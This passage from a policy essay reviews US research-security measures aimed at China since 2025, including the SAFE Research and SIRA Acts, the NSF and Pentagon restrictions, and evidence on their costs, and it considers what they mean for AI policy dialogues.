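### The SAFE Research Act and its successors

Since 2025, American policy has moved from training researchers towards forbidding them to work with certain partners. The main advocate of this change is John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican who chairs the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

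*House Proposes Banning Federal Funds for Researchers with ‘Hostile’ Foreign Ties* (Zhang, 2025) described Moolenaar's SAFE Research Act, which the House passed as part of its annual defence bill. The Act would have denied federal money to researchers affiliated with a "hostile foreign entity", and for five years after they cut the connection, unless they cut it within 90 days of the Act's passage. Applicants would also have had to disclose five years of collaborations, gifts and travel involving China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. A professor who had attended one dialogue in Beijing would have had to list the trip on every grant application for five years. Disclosing a trip is not an offence, but the requirement might well have deterred cautious professors from attending.

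The Association of American Universities and an association of public universities objected to the bill's "enormously broad definitions". They argued that it would force universities to abandon many harmless partnerships, and that existing disclosure rules were working. The Asian American Scholar Forum warned that enforcement could be biased against scientists of Chinese descent. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, pointed out that the ban on teaching relationships contradicted exemptions in the CHIPS and Science Act.

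Congress left the SAFE Research Act out of the final defence bill, according to Duke University's *NDAA Text Released, Vote Expected Wednesday*. But the bill extended existing limits on Pentagon funding for research with certain foreign institutions, as an AAU summary shows.

Moolenaar tried again in May 2026 with the U.S. House of Representatives' *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026), or SIRA Act. The bill would restrict what researchers may do with federal money rather than who may receive it. Nobody could use a federal award to collaborate with an institution on any of 14 named government lists, or with a person associated with such an institution. Agencies could grant waivers case by case but would have to explain each one to Congress within 30 days.

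Choate's *Proposed SIRA Act May Signal Expanded Restrictions on Foreign Research Collaborations* (2026) warns that the bill's definition of collaboration covers routine activities, including co-authorship, data sharing and visiting posts, though only as part of a federally funded award. A dialogue funded by private foundations would fall outside the definition, but a professor who charged the flight to a federal grant might still be covered.

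Federal agencies have acted without waiting for Congress. *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (Quaggin, 2026) reported in July that the National Science Foundation (NSF) was replacing case-by-case approval with a full ban. The University of New Mexico (2026) told its researchers that from 1 October they would have to certify compliance when submitting proposals. According to the University of Regina's *Research Security Weekly Update* (2026), *Science* expected the policy to end almost all NSF-funded work with Chinese scientists, because the lists of flagged institutions include hundreds of leading Chinese institutions.

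The policy also bars senior researchers on NSF awards from holding positions at listed institutions, as the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar* explains. A professor can apparently still attend a dialogue hosted by a listed university, but should probably decline an honorary title there.

Peck (2026) reported in *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* that the Pentagon had ordered 30 universities to review their foreign ties or risk losing federal funding. The audits ended more than 80 collaborations with Chinese entities, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar* (2026). China Daily's *Pentagon list threatens US science edge* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had also added some of China's most prominent universities to its research blacklist. Chinese university centres host several of the AI dialogues, so American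 convenors now need to check the lists before each round.

AAU reports that in June a Senate committee approved a defence bill that would make the Pentagon's research-security programme permanent and require every university with more than $50 million a year in federal research funding to have a chief research security officer.

### What is known about benefits and costs

JASON, a group of independent scientists that advises the US government, has written at least three reports on research security for the NSF. Its 2019 report, *Fundamental Research Security*, treated foreign influence as a serious problem but found that its scale was poorly defined. It recommended treating most undisclosed foreign commitments as breaches of research integrity and investigating them like other misconduct. *Research Program on Research Security* (2023) advised the NSF on setting up a programme to study research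 security.

JASON's 2024 report, *Safeguarding the Research Enterprise*, acknowledged that a lot had changed since President Reagan endorsed open fundamental research in 1985. According to the Congressional Research Service, the changes included commercial technology's growing military importance and China's policy of combining civilian and military research. JASON still concluded that Reagan's principles were sound, and advised the NSF to consider sensitive topics as they arose instead of keeping a comprehensive list of sensitive fields. The NSF's new ban doesn't list fields either, but it leaves much less room for judging each project separately.

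No public study seems to show how many leaks these rules have prevented. In January 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that agencies hadn't fully assessed their safeguards against foreign influence, according to Legis1. Figures such as the Pentagon's 80 terminated collaborations measure how active officials have been. Some of those partnerships may have helped China's army, while others may have produced ordinary papers that anyone could read.

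There is better evidence of harm, though most of it concerns investigations and political tension rather than training or travel advice. *Science* reported that by early 2023 the NIH had written to universities about 246 scientists, most of them Asian, and that 103 had lost their jobs. Ruixue Jia and colleagues (2024) compared American life scientists who had collaborated with colleagues in China to those who had collaborated with colleagues in other countries. After the NIH investigations began, the output of those with Chinese collaborators fell relative to that of the others, particularly in fields that had relied more on NIH money and Chinese partners.

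*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) found that between 2016 and 2019 ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 per cent less likely to choose an American doctoral programme. The productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists already in the United States fell by 2 to 6 per cent, which the researchers linked to growing anti-Chinese sentiment. Visa policy and the trade war date from the same period, so these declines can't be attributed to research-security measures alone.

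None of these studies looked at policy dialogues. An experienced think-tank scholar probably has less to fear than a young biologist who depends on federal grants, and may hardly notice the rules. Scientists of Chinese descent, who can often follow both sides of a conversation better than the other participants, have the most reason to stay away from these dialogues.

### The security agencies' reply

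Officials who favour strict rules think their critics focus on the wrong harms. NCSC argues that the harm from stolen research may be irreversible even if the authorities eventually catch the thief. On this view, waiting for proof that safeguards work risks permanent losses. In *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement*, Moolenaar told a July 2026 hearing that the issue was no longer whether China diverts American research but how to stop it.

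They also reject the idea that universities can police themselves. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *How to Stop China's Theft of Taxpayer-Funded Research* (2026) accompanied the release of more than 700 pages of records from NSF investigations. The records describe researchers who hid Chinese appointments, salaries and talent-programme contracts, sometimes for several years and at more than one institution. The committee argues that such violations are more than administrative mistakes.

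The agencies respond to worries about discrimination by saying that their concern is the Chinese government and its intelligence services. NCSC says this explicitly, and Prabhakar's guidelines require institutions to protect researchers' rights. This describes the policy fairly, but a scientist deciding whether to accept an invitation will also remember what happened to colleagues.

The case records are good evidence for disclosure rules, since some researchers plainly hid information they were required to disclose to their funders. They are weaker evidence for banning whole institutions, because they mostly concern what people hid rather than what China learned. They have little bearing on a dialogue whose guests attend openly and take no salary.

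The argument about irreversible harm applies much better to dialogues. Nobody can take back a remark about an unreleased model, and a list of topics and a debrief take very little effort. A ban on joint research is far more burdensome and wouldn't stop anyone from answering a question over dinner. NCSC or its British counterpart could help by adding a page to its travel advice listing which facts about AI are worth protecting. The Frontier Model Forum has already drawn up something similar for biological safety tests.
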